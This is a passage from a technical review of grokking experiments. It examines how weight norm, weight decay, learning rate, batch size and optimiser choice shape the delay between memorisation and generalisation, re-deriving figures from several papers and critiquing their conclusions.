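Rescaling all the weights after every step froze the norm, keeping V at V_mem. None of the 6 runs across the two conditions that prevented shrinkage generalised, while the unchanged networks generalised after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. This is strong evidence that shrinking matters, at least in this network.

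The single rescaling fits the theory less well. It immediately lowered V by 19%, which the formula predicts should shorten the delay by about 440 steps, but the median change was an increase of 80 steps (95% confidence interval −353 to +419). The predicted change lies just outside this interval, although three seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Truong and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 makes them smaller but keeps their proportions, so it hardly changes which answer the network ranks first. To generalise, the network has to change those proportions too. They measured this change as the angle between the current weights and the weights at t_mem. The angle was about 47° when test accuracy reached 50%, but only reached 10° to 13° in the networks that didn't generalise. They therefore propose that generalising requires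 both a small enough V and a large enough angle.

This makes the formula harder to interpret. In their measurements, V settles about four times faster than the angle, and in most of the paper they conclude that the change of direction limits the speed. But in their discussion of the rescaling test, they call the shrinkage the slower process. If the change of direction is the limit, V may work well in the formula mainly because V and the direction change together during normal training.

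### Holding the norm at a chosen level

"Frozen" networks might also generalise eventually. Truong and colleagues tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, using a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 59, with 16 seeds and η = 0.001. From shortly after memorisation, they held the weight norm at various percentages of its usual value at generalisation. They define t_gen as the first step with 90% test accuracy.

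| Norm held at | Median t_gen |
|---|---|
| 85% of the usual value | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

From 85% to 125%, each additional 10 percentage points roughly doubled t_gen. Above 125%, t_gen rose more slowly. The runs were identical until after memorisation, so they all had the same t_mem, and τ increased by the same factor as t_gen, about 19 from the first row to the last.

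At 130%, all 12 networks generalised within the budget of 160,000 steps, the slowest in under 47,000, but none did so before step 20,000. A budget of 20,000 steps would have made it look as if the high norm prevented generalisation, which is how Truong and colleagues had read an earlier version of the experiment.

The six failures in the first-passage paper are therefore probably censored runs. In those runs, V stayed at about five times V*, so the norm was more than twice its usual value at generalisation. No one has measured how long a network takes to generalise at such a high norm, but it probably takes far more than 30,000 steps. Truong and colleagues found no norm at which generalisation becomes impossible, though they can't rule one out above the range they tested.

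Because networks can generalise at a wide range of norms, V* isn't a norm they must reach before they can generalise. The formula can still work because t_gen rises steeply with the norm. A network held 20% above the usual norm takes between four and five times as long to generalise. During normal training, then, the network would make little progress while the norm is high and most of its progress near the end of the norm's fall, which looks much like crossing a threshold.

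Networks held at 100% of the usual norm took about as long to generalise as normally trained ones, so repeated rescaling did not cause the delay by itself. Stronger weight decay can't explain the long delays either, because it only lowers the norm. Below the usual norm, the effects of a low norm and stronger weight decay can't be told apart, because both sped up generalisation by about the same amount.

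In the same experiment, with the norm held at 100% so that the weights couldn't shrink, raising η eightfold cut t_gen from 4,077 to 1,256 steps, a factor of about three. At 115% and 130%, the factor was only about 1.7. If the delay were proportional to 1/η, it would have fallen by a factor of eight. The smaller reduction fits the idea that the learning rate normally shortens the delay partly by making the weights shrink faster. It also means that η would cancel from τ only if the norm is free to fall.

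### Where the theory stops working

The weight norm is a useful measure only if larger weights change what the network computes. LayerNorm removes this effect for the weights just before it, because doubling them does not change its output.

Truong and colleagues compared one-layer attention networks with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15% to 17% across training fractions, compared with 1% to 2% in the network without attention. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last LayerNorm, stayed nearly constant. Holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed t_gen by at most a factor of about two.

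Without LayerNorm, median t_gen was 718 steps with the norm held at 85% of its usual value, 6,608 at 100% and 73,966 at 115%. Raising the norm by 15% made generalisation about eleven times slower, compared with about three times in the earlier network, which had no attention.

It is odd, then, that freezing the norm had such a clear effect in the first-passage paper, whose one-layer transformer has LayerNorm according to its appendix. This may be because an update of a given length turns large weights by a smaller angle than small ones, so freezing the norm at a high value would act like a low learning rate. The small angles in the frozen runs fit this explanation. It may also matter that Truong and colleagues froze the total norm in one paper and held separate groups of weights in the other.

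Sparse parity, the task of telling whether a few particular bits contain an odd number of 1s, is a different kind of limit on the theory. In the norm-separation paper, Truong and colleagues trained 15 networks on strings of 20, 30 or 40 bits with λ = 1. After memorisation, V rose to between 1.6 and 2 times V_mem, and there was no delay. They argue that this confirms the theory, which predicts a delay only if the memorising solution has larger weights than the general one.

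But the result depends on the settings as well as the task, since Pearce and colleagues' networks generalised late on essentially the same problem with moderate weight decay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues also found grokking on sparse parity. On that task, the norm at generalisation changed with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had no more effect than weaker weight decay would have had. They suggest that sparse parity has many general solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one, but haven't tested this.

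Finally, the formula has λ in the denominator, so it predicts an infinite delay without weight decay. Yet grokking occurs without weight decay in the best-known run by Power and colleagues and in the model of Gning and Dohmatob. Grokked tickets also generalise sooner than full networks that start with the same norm. So other processes can also lead a network to generalise. When λ is small, one of them may finish before the weights have shrunk far enough, making the delay shorter than the 1/λ rule predicts.

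## Weight decay in experiments

If the grokking delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights, doubling λ should halve it. Four sets of experiments vary λ widely enough to test this, but none reports τ. Kataria fits a law for t_gen, Manir and Rupa report the difference t_gen − t_mem, and Truong and colleagues report mainly t_gen in both of their sweeps. Minegishi and colleagues report τ, but they varied the pruning rate. For weight decay, we have to calculate τ from the published figures, and we can do this for only some of the runs.

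### A transformer at eight values of λ

In their norm-separation paper, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 at eight values of λ, with ten seeds for each. They trained on half the table in batches of 512, using AdamW with η = 0.001. For this sweep they list t_gen but not t_mem. But they also give the average delay difference multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio. Undoing those two steps gives approximate values for the difference, t_mem and τ:

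| λ | Generalised | t_gen | Delay difference | t_mem | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,125 | 575 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,190 | 710 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,110 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |

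The value for λ = 1 is probably about right. In a separate experiment with the same settings, Truong and colleagues list the memorisation and generalisation times for each of ten seeds, and τ ranges from 1.8 to 2.8 with a geometric mean of 2.2. The value for λ = 0.1 is less certain. The averages and standard deviations of t_gen are consistent with accuracy being checked every 500 steps, so most of those networks probably memorised before the first check, and their true τ could be well above 22.

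Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the difference falls by a factor of 12 while t_mem roughly doubles, so the relative gap, τ − 1, falls by a factor of more than 20. The difference alone therefore understates the change in τ. τ would not have changed if stronger weight decay had reduced t_mem by the same factor as the difference.

Over the same range, t_gen fell sixfold, less than the tenfold fall predicted by a strict 1/λ rule. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the norms, because V_mem is smaller at high λ. But the logarithm of the norm ratio changes only from 1.94 to 2.28, which would reduce the predicted fall to about 8.5-fold. A simpler explanation is that t_gen includes t_mem, which weight decay lengthens. After subtracting t_mem, the fall is slightly steeper than 1/λ.

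### Too little weight decay

Truong and colleagues stopped the runs at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 after 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.1 the networks needed 12,700 steps, so by the 1/λ rule they would need more than 100,000 at λ = 0.01. The researchers note that V had hardly fallen by the end of the weakest runs, and conclude that there was no norm gap to drive generalisation. But at λ = 0.001, weight decay alone can remove only about 3% of V in 15,000 steps, so a run that was stopped too early to generalise would show the same small drop.

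Manir and Rupa allowed up to 400,000 steps. They trained a four-layer network on 20% of the addition table, using SGD with momentum and η = 0.03, with three seeds for each value of λ:

| λ (four-layer network, SGD) | Generalised | Mean delay difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorised, but did not generalise |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
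| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |

From λ = 0.0001 to λ = 0.001, the difference falls by a factor of 8.7, close to the predicted 10. Extending the 1/λ rule below λ = 0.0001 gives a delay of 440,000 steps at λ = 0.00005 and 2.2 million steps at λ = 0.00001. The first is just beyond the budget, and one of the three seeds did finish in time. The failures at low λ are therefore what we would expect if these networks were simply slow.

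Manir and Rupa describe a narrow "Goldilocks" zone between λ = 0.0005 and λ = 0.001, but every seed generalised over a tenfold range of λ. A larger training budget would probably extend that range to lower values.

### Too much weight decay

The upper limit is much sharper. At λ = 0.002, the four-layer networks did not reach 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps, so t_mem and τ are undefined. At λ = 0.001, all three seeds memorised and generalised faster than at any other setting.

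The limit also depends on the network. Manir and Rupa's two-layer network memorised by step 1,000 with the same λ = 0.002 (and a lower η of 0.01). In another experiment at λ = 0.002, they trained narrower four-layer networks with three different activation functions (the formulas that neurons apply to their inputs). With GELU, the function used in the sweep above, none of the five seeds generalised. Two did with ReLU, after an average delay of about 266,000 steps, and three did with tanh, after about 243,000. At λ = 0.0005, with wider layers and a higher learning rate, GELU was the fastest of the three and all five of its seeds generalised. Manir and Rupa conclude that GELU helps only when weight decay is weak enough to allow memorisation.

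Strong weight decay also caused failures in Truong and colleagues' transformers. At λ = 2, only three of ten seeds generalised, after an average of 43,667 steps, about twenty times as long as at λ = 1. V at memorisation was already as low as V at the end of training, so these networks may have memorised very late. If so, their t_gen would be very large but their τ would be close to 1, making them slow learners and not examples of grokking. At λ = 5, no seeds generalised. The paper gives no V_mem for this setting, which suggests that none memorised either.

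Other transformers and simpler networks trained with AdamW can generalise under stronger weight decay. In their first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues report three runs at λ = 2 that generalised after a median of 1,400 steps, though they add that runs at this value do not always finish. Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalised at λ = 3, and all three of Manir and Rupa's transformers did at λ = 5. These three sets of experiments used the whole training set in every update, while the norm-separation paper used batches of 512. The noisier gradients from smaller batches might make it harder for a network to keep its weights from shrinking under strong decay, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

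Manir and Rupa's transformer results are also much noisier than those for their four-layer network:

| λ (transformer, AdamW) | Generalised | Mean delay difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 141,454 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,010 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 12,166 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 42,771 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 10,583 |

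They conclude that λ = 5 is best and that the usual λ = 1 makes the delay 1.83 times as long. But in their larger samples, with five seeds at each value, the mean difference was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. The sweep shows that λ = 0.1 is much slower than the higher values, but it isn't enough to rank those from 0.5 to 5.

Both times are available for a few of these settings. On addition, τ is between 21 and 28 for the four-layer network at λ = 0.0005 and between 9 and 38 for the transformer at λ = 1. On multiplication, it is between 12 and 16 for the four-layer network at λ = 0.001 and between 11 and 33 for the transformer at λ = 5. These ratios are rough because 17 of the 20 networks have a recorded t_mem of 2,000, apparently the time of the first accuracy check. Any effect of λ on t_mem before that check would not be recorded.

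### Why λ = 1 means different things to different optimisers

The best λ that Manir and Rupa found for the transformer is 5,000 times the best value for the four-layer network. Their default values, 1 for AdamW and 0.002 for SGD, differ by a factor of 500. Most of this gap comes from the difference in optimisers.

In plain gradient descent, a weight keeps its size only if its gradient is about as large as λ times the weight. AdamW rescales even tiny gradients to roughly 1, so a weight can keep its size as long as λ times the weight is below about 1. Because gradients are usually far smaller than 1, networks trained with AdamW can withstand a much larger λ.

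In the first-passage transformer of Truong and colleagues, the gradient at memorisation is only 0.05. Under plain gradient descent, the pull of weight decay at that point would be about 109 with λ = 1 and about 0.2 with λ = 0.002. Gradients are larger earlier in training, but evidently not large enough to overcome the pull at λ = 1. When Truong and colleagues trained the network with plain gradient descent at λ = 1, training accuracy never went above 1.9% in 20,000 steps with any of three seeds.

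The norm-separation paper reports the same result with five seeds. Under plain gradient descent, V fell below 0.001 and no network memorised, while all five AdamW networks generalised and ended with V at about 233.

Comparing ηλ, the fraction by which the weights shrink per step, closes some of the gap. For Manir and Rupa's best settings, ηλ is 0.00003 with SGD and 0.005 with AdamW, a ratio of about 170 instead of 5,000. In PyTorch's standard SGD, momentum accumulates the weight decay term as well as the gradient, so the usual momentum setting of 0.9 makes weight decay about ten times as strong in the long run. If Manir and Rupa used this version, the ratio falls to about 17.

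Definitions of weight decay also vary. Some researchers add a penalty of λV to the loss, whose gradient is 2λ times the weights rather than λ times, so the same λ shrinks them twice as fast. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by trying two weight-decay values, one twice the other, and plain gradient descent failed with both.

### Kataria's fitted law

Kataria fitted one formula to the 297 runs that generalised in the sweep of 384 configurations:

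t_gen ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

H is the width of the network (the number of units in each hidden layer) and D is the training fraction.

| Setting | Exponent | Standard error | Doubling it divides t_gen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width H | −0.27 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Training fraction D | −2.04 | 0.12 | 4.1 |
| Learning rate η | −0.50 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Weight decay λ | −0.64 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

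The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of t_gen (R² = 0.732). Adding a term for the task and terms that let the effect of one setting depend on another raises this to 82%. Kataria also tested how well the larger model extrapolates by leaving out all the runs at one value of λ and predicting them from the rest. Half the predictions were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and a tenth by a factor of more than 3.4. The predictions are accurate enough to plan a sweep but not to decide when to stop a particular run.

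The amount of data (D) and weight decay (λ) made about the same difference to t_gen in this sweep. According to the formula, raising D from 30% to 97% divides t_gen by about 11, and raising λ thirtyfold, from its lowest to its highest value, divides it by about 9. Kataria calls the amount of data the dominant influence because its exponent is the steepest, but D can only vary about threefold over that range.

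### Why the exponents disagree

The theory predicts that the delay difference is proportional to λ^(−1), which is a much stronger effect than Kataria's −0.64. The first-passage paper has an exponent of 1.26 ± 0.21 for the inverse dependence, or −1.26 in Kataria's notation. The other values below come from fitting a power law to the published averages or medians:

| Runs | Range of λ | Quantity | Exponent of λ |
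|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria, all runs that generalised | 0.1 to 3 | t_gen | −0.64 |
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation transformer | 0.1 to 1 | t_gen | −0.79 |
| The same runs | 0.1 to 1 | difference | −1.09 |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage transformer | 0.097 to 2 | t_gen | −1.19 |
| First-passage network without attention | 0.5 to 2 | t_gen | −1.0 |
| Manir and Rupa, four-layer network | 0.0001 to 0.001 | difference | −0.95 |

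Part of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers measured t_gen or the difference t_gen − t_mem. In the norm-separation runs, switching from the difference to t_gen changes the exponent from −1.09 to −0.79, because t_mem makes up more than half of t_gen at λ = 1. In the first-passage transformer, t_mem is about 200 of the 3,000 steps at λ = 1, so including it hardly matters.

Pooling probably matters more. Kataria's exponent is an average over all training fractions, including 70% and 97%, where networks can generalise soon after they memorise. In those runs, t_gen consists mostly of t_mem, which stronger weight decay does not shorten. One of Kataria's additional terms supports this explanation, because it weakens the effect of λ as D grows. If the model uses natural logarithms centred on their averages, the exponent of λ is about −0.9 at D = 30% and −0.4 at D = 97%. The other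 experiments in the table all trained on 50% of the data or less, and Kataria's result for small D is close to theirs.

(Another of these terms has a coefficient of −0.23 for width and weight decay together. Kataria interprets it as wider networks being less sensitive to weight decay, but a negative coefficient makes the λ exponent steeper as width increases, which means that they are more sensitive.)

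The type of network is a less likely explanation. The first-passage network without attention has two hidden layers of 512 units, much like Kataria's widest networks, and uses the same activation function. Its median t_gen fell from 5,800 steps at λ = 0.5 to 1,420 at λ = 2, almost exactly the fourfold drop that 1/λ scaling predicts. The comparison covers only two values of λ, with four runs each, but it shows that t_gen can scale as 1/λ in networks of this kind.

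The censored runs, most of which have low λ, also bias Kataria's exponent towards zero. Fast runs may do the same, because at high λ some networks generalise within a few hundred steps, and t_gen can't fall much further.

Differences in how far the norm has to fall probably don't explain the weaker effect. Kataria tracked the weights in 20 configurations. In the 14 with a substantial delay, the norm at generalisation was typically 42% of the norm at memorisation. In the first-passage transformer, Truong and colleagues found that V was about 19.5% of V_mem when test accuracy reached 50%, so the norm was about 44% of its value at memorisation. This proportion was fairly stable across their settings. If it is stable in general, the logarithm in the delay formula is nearly constant, and the difference between generalisation time and memorisation time should be close to proportional to 1/λ.

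The first-passage exponent, −1.26, is instead steeper than the theory predicts. If ±0.21 is a standard error, the gap could be due to chance. But the correction factor κ also changes with λ, lying between 0.19 and 0.27 for λ from 0.1 to 1 and reaching 0.51 at λ = 2. A higher κ means faster shrinkage for the same ηλ, so stronger weight decay would shorten the delay by more than its direct effect.

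### Is there a boundary near λ = 1?

In the abstract of the paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Kataria describes a sharp boundary at λ of about 1 between configurations that grok and those that don't. The paper also states that generalisation is suppressed below this boundary, however long training lasts.

The sweep doesn't support this. It includes 192 configurations with λ = 0.1 or 0.3. Even if all 28 diverged runs and all 59 runs that failed to generalise were among them, 105 would still have generalised. Kataria's repeated runs include six configurations with λ below 1, and all six generalised with all five seeds. The only repeated run that failed had λ = 3.

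If there is a sharp change, it is probably at a lower λ. Kataria reports that fewer than 60% of runs generalised at λ = 0.1 and nearly all did at λ = 1 or above, and that the rate rises from under 60% to over 95% within a factor of three in λ. The only value the sweep tested between 0.1 and 1 is 0.3. At least 164 runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 were completed, so if both values had success rates below 60%, more than 65 runs would have failed, but only 59 failed in the whole sweep. The rate at λ = 0.3 was therefore at least 60%, and a rise within a factor of three must be between 0.1 and 0.3.

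Even that jump may only reflect the budget of 150,000 steps. One of the repeated configurations, with λ = 0.1, D = 50% and η = 0.003, took 13,120 steps on average. By Kataria's formula, the same network with D = 30% and η = 0.001 would take about 64,000. If it took 2.4 times as long as predicted, it would exceed the budget, and errors of that size are not rare in such predictions. A gradual increase in t_gen would then look like a sudden drop in the share of networks that generalise.

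Other experiments show that networks can generalise below λ = 1 given enough time. All ten of the norm-separation transformers generalised at λ = 0.1. So did all three of Manir and Rupa's, but their average delay of 202,667 steps is longer than Kataria's step limit. Power and colleagues' best-known network generalised with no weight decay, after nearly a million steps.

Kataria conjectures that below the boundary the memorising solution is stable, so a network that reaches it stays there. Truong and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the gradient is exactly zero, because any positive λ then keeps shrinking the weights. In real training the gradient is never exactly zero, and a small remaining training error could in principle balance weak decay and hold the network in place. Testing this would require continuing the failed runs at λ = 0.1 well past 150,000 steps and checking whether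 the weights were still changing.

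## Learning rate, batch size and optimiser in experiments

In the simplest theory, raising the learning rate η speeds up memorisation and weight shrinkage equally, so η cancels from the ratio τ. Checking this requires measuring both t_mem and t_gen at several learning rates, with weight decay λ held fixed. The most detailed sweep includes only t_gen, but its results are uneven enough to cast doubt on the cancellation.

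### One transformer at five learning rates

In their norm-separation paper, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with λ = 1 and five seeds for each learning rate η. The set-up otherwise matched their weight-decay sweep, with a batch size of 512. They allowed up to 200,000 steps at the lowest learning rate.

| η | Generalised | Mean t_gen | η divided by | t_gen multiplied by | Power of 1/η |
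|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 of 5 | 840 | – | – | – |
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 1,760 | 2 | 2.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 5,280 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.6 |
| 0.0002 | 5 of 5 | 35,680 | 2.5 | 6.76 | 2.1 |
| 0.0001 | 4 of 5 | 100,350 | 2 | 2.81 | 1.5 |

Truong and colleagues call these successive halvings and expect each one to roughly double t_gen. But the third reduction, from 0.0005 to 0.0002, is a factor of 2.5, so the 6.76-fold increase in t_gen is slightly less extreme than it looks. The last column corrects for the unequal reductions. Its values would all be 1 if t_gen were proportional to 1/η, but only the first is close. Over the whole range, η fell by a factor of 20 and t_gen grew by a factor of 119.

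The final factor of 2.81 is probably too low, because the average leaves out the seed that didn't generalise. Counting that run as 200,000 steps raises the mean to about 120,000 and the factor to 3.4.

The paper reports that a straight-line fit of t_gen against 1/η has an R² of 0.92, and takes this as confirmation that t_gen is inversely proportional to η. But the line has a large negative intercept, and gives a t_gen of about −70 steps at η = 0.001 and −5,400 at η = 0.002. R² is high mainly because the two slowest settings account for most of the variation in t_gen.

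Truong and colleagues don't list t_mem for this sweep, so we can't calculate τ. In another experiment with the same settings and η = 0.001, nine of ten networks memorised at step 800. Taking that as a starting point, we can ask what τ would be if t_mem were proportional to 1/η, and how long memorisation would have to take for τ to stay the same:

| η | t_mem if proportional to 1/η | Resulting τ | t_mem needed for τ = 2.2 |
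|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 400 | 2.1 | 380 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 2.2 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,600 | 3.3 | 2,400 |
| 0.0002 | 4,000 | 8.9 | 16,200 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | 12.5 | 45,600 |

For η to cancel, the slowest networks would have needed about 45,600 steps, or nearly 5,000 passes through the training set, to memorise it. That is possible, but it seems more likely that τ rose as η fell. Repeating the sweep and recording when training accuracy reaches 99% could settle the question.

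### Why did the slow runs take so long?

η × t_gen rose from 1.7 to 10 as η was reduced. Truong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the noise floor under V, the sum of the squared weights. But a lower η also lowers this floor, which should make the target easier to reach. By their formula, η × t_gen should then have fallen slightly.

They also suggest that V at memorisation (V_mem) might depend on η. The delay depends on the logarithm of V_mem / V_post, where V_post is V after generalisation. To explain the rise in η × t_gen between η = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, this ratio would have to increase from about 13 to more than a million.

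They also suggest that, at low learning rates, the time between reaching a small norm and generalising is no longer negligible. This is harder to rule out. If true, something other than the shrinking of the weights would limit how quickly the network generalises, perhaps the slow change in the weights' direction that they measured in their later work.

They also varied η and λ together, with five seeds for each of nine combinations. If the product ηλ alone determined t_gen, ηλ × t_gen would be the same in every run. Its average was 9.58, but its standard deviation was about 2.7 times that. The runs with λ = 2 may account for much of this spread, because in the weight-decay sweep the three networks that generalised at λ = 2 had an average ηλ × t_gen of about 87.

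### Other estimates of the effect

The same group's first-passage paper covers the same range of η, from 0.0001 to 0.002, and fits a power of 1.02 ± 0.08, almost exactly the inverse proportionality that the theory predicts. Several other estimates are lower. In this table, a more negative exponent means that raising η shortens t_gen more:

| Runs | Exponent of η | Doubling η divides t_gen by |
|---|---|---|
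| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation transformer | −1.66 | 3.2 |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage transformer | −1.02 | 2.0 |
| Truong and colleagues, network without attention, λ = 3 | −0.85 | 1.8 |
| Kataria, all runs that generalised | −0.50 | 1.4 |
| Truong and colleagues, weight norm held fixed | −0.26 to −0.57 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

(The first exponent comes from fitting a power law to the published averages. The third comes from a sevenfold change in t_gen over a tenfold range of η, and the last from the change over an eightfold range.)

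The two transformers at the top differ in batch size, among other things. The first-passage paper used the whole training set for every update, so its gradients had no sampling noise. Perhaps this noise helps networks generalise at high learning rates and becomes too weak to help at low ones, but that could explain only part of the difference. If weakening noise were the only cause, η × t_gen should have approached the full-batch value of about 3 to 5. It reached 10 in the slowest minibatch runs, even though those networks had more training data.

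Kataria's sweep covers learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, much higher than the two transformer sweeps, and overlaps with them only between 0.001 and 0.002. The effect is likely to be weaker at the high end because some networks already generalise within a few hundred steps, training becomes unstable, and the floor under V rises with η. So an exponent of −0.50 there doesn't contradict −1.02 at lower rates, but neither exponent is safe to use outside its own range.

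None of these exponents is enough to determine τ. With Kataria's exponent, for example, τ would be independent of η only if t_mem were proportional to 1/√η. If t_mem were proportional to 1/η, raising the learning rate would shorten memorisation by a larger factor than generalisation, and τ would rise.

The last row of the table helps show how η acts. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues describe the effect of η at a fixed norm as roughly twofold. When the norm was free to fall, t_gen changed sevenfold over a similar range of η, although that experiment also used stronger weight decay. The norm at generalisation barely changed across those learning rates (48.9, 48.7 and 49.1). A higher η therefore seems to speed up generalisation mostly by bringing the network to the same norm sooner.

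Lyle and colleagues, whose work Truong and colleagues discuss, argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. It rises if η goes up or the weights shrink, so it could explain both effects, but it doesn't explain why the weight norm affects t_gen so strongly in this network. Raising the held norm from 85% to 130% of its usual value makes each update about 1.5 times smaller relative to the weights, and it made t_gen 19 times longer. Changing η by a factor of eight changed t_gen only two- or threefold. The weight norm must have some further effect, probably because the size of the weights also changes how strongly the network favours one answer over another.

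### Severity and the learning rate

Grokking severity falls as the learning rate rises in the experiments of Cullen and colleagues. Severity is roughly the delay difference divided by the run length T, so a general speed-up lowers it without changing τ. Severity can even fall while τ rises:

| Learning rate (invented runs) | t_mem | t_gen | Severity, T = 100,000 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10,000 | 0.095 | 20 |
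| Higher | 100 | 4,000 | 0.039 | 40 |

The gap between memorisation and generalisation therefore takes up less of the run when severity falls, but this doesn't necessarily mean that generalisation comes sooner relative to memorisation.

Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move from one group of low-error solutions to another, and they compare the groups by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the trained network's error is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power of this coefficient. A lower coefficient therefore means that more of the nearby networks work almost as well. With ε = 0.01, for instance, a coefficient of 2 gives a volume proportional to 0.0001, and a coefficient of 3 gives one proportional to 0.000001.

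In their account, the memorising solution has a higher coefficient than the general one. According to statistical theory, the solution with the lower coefficient is favoured when both fit the training data about equally well. When they estimated the coefficient during training, its path correlated with severity across settings and followed the onset of generalisation.

This explains why a network might end up with the general solution, but not how long it takes. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction. Their formulas address which solution is preferred, and they leave the timing to the optimiser and study it by experiment. The correlation with severity doesn't settle what happens to τ either, because a run at double speed would also move through its sequence of coefficients twice as fast. (In the paper's derivations, η is the strength of a penalty on the weights and λ is the learning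 coefficient, so the symbols are easy to misread.)

### Batch size

The batch size b is the number of examples used for each update. Smaller batches give noisier gradients. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, model training as a steady drift plus random noise whose strength is proportional to √(η/b). From this they derive an approximate law for the delay difference, which they call τ:

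t_gen − t_mem ≈ (s / ηλ) × log(R_mem / R_gen) + c₁ / (bλ) + c₂ / λ²

R_mem and R_gen are the weight norms at memorisation and generalisation, ignoring the effect of noise. s is the typical gradient size, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the task. The first term is the shrinkage time multiplied by s.

The factor s appears because Luo and colleagues use Adam with a weight penalty added to the gradient, instead of AdamW. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, s, and so divides the penalty by s too. The weights therefore shrink faster when gradients are smaller. Larger batches average out more of the noise, and when noise makes up most of the gradient, s is proportional to 1/√b, where b is the batch size.

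Quadrupling the batch size should therefore halve the first term, so the network generalises after fewer updates. But each epoch now has only a quarter as many steps, so half as many steps take twice as many epochs and process twice as many examples.

AdamW, which most of the transformer experiments use, applies weight decay separately and doesn't divide it by s. This benefit of larger batches therefore shouldn't carry over to it.

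The last two terms of the law don't contain η. If they are positive, raising the learning rate brings diminishing returns, and a fitted exponent would be between −1 and 0. If they are negative, the exponent would be below −1, as in the norm-separation sweep. Luo and colleagues treat c₁ and c₂ as constants for each task, so the law doesn't determine their signs.

Noise also affects the norm at which a network memorises. The theory predicts that the square of this norm first falls and then rises as η/b increases. At generalisation, the squared norm should increase roughly in line with η/λ. The delay depends on both norms through a logarithm, so moderate changes in them should change it only slightly.

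To test these predictions, Luo and colleagues trained a small network without attention to combine permutations of five objects and to add modulo 127. They started from η = 0.001, λ = 0.0001 and b = 100, varied these values, and trained ten networks at each setting. The delay followed the predicted curves for η, λ and b, and the squared norm at memorisation had the predicted U shape when they varied η.

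This supports the general shape of the law more than its details, because the curves contain constants that depend on the task. The derivation assumes a small learning rate and large batches, so it doesn't apply when η/b is large. Luo and colleagues derive no matching law for t_mem, so it is unclear how batch size should change the delay ratio.

Two comparisons suggest that the ratio can change a lot. One is between Truong and colleagues' two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, both with η = 0.001 and λ = 1:

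| Training set-up | t_mem in epochs | t_gen in epochs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the table, batches of 512 | about 87 | about 196 | about 2 |
| 40% of the table, full batch | about 200 | about 3,000 | about 15 |

The network trained with small batches took fewer epochs both to memorise and to generalise, and the reduction was much larger for generalisation. It also had more training data, which is known to shorten the delay, so the difference can't be attributed to batch size alone.

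In Jeong and colleagues' experiments on permutations, ordinary networks had a very long grokking delay in the main experiment but almost none with mini-batches. A direct test would vary only the batch size and report the memorisation and generalisation times, preferably in epochs as well as steps.

### Gradient descent and AdamW

At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay overwhelms the small gradients of plain gradient descent. Truong and colleagues trained 13 networks this way for the norm-separation and first-passage papers, and none memorised the training set, while all eight trained with AdamW generalised.

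Gradient descent has no t_mem at these settings, so it has no τ, and these runs can't show which optimiser has the longer delay. They also cover only one combination of η and λ, without momentum or learning-rate warmup.

Manir and Rupa's networks grokked under SGD with momentum at λ = 0.002 and below. This contradicts the norm-separation paper's claim that researchers have seen grokking only with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

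The same paper recommends switching from SGD to AdamW to shorten the delay by about 41%, because it measured a shrinkage rate 41% above ηλ. The correct baseline is 2ηλ, so AdamW slows the shrinkage. Even if ηλ were the right baseline, a rate 1.41 times as fast would shorten the delay by only 29%.

A fair comparison would tune η and λ separately for each optimiser and report both the memorisation and generalisation times. Manir and Rupa's experiments come closest to this. Their ranges of τ for SGD and AdamW overlap, but the networks differ and the values of t_mem are rough.

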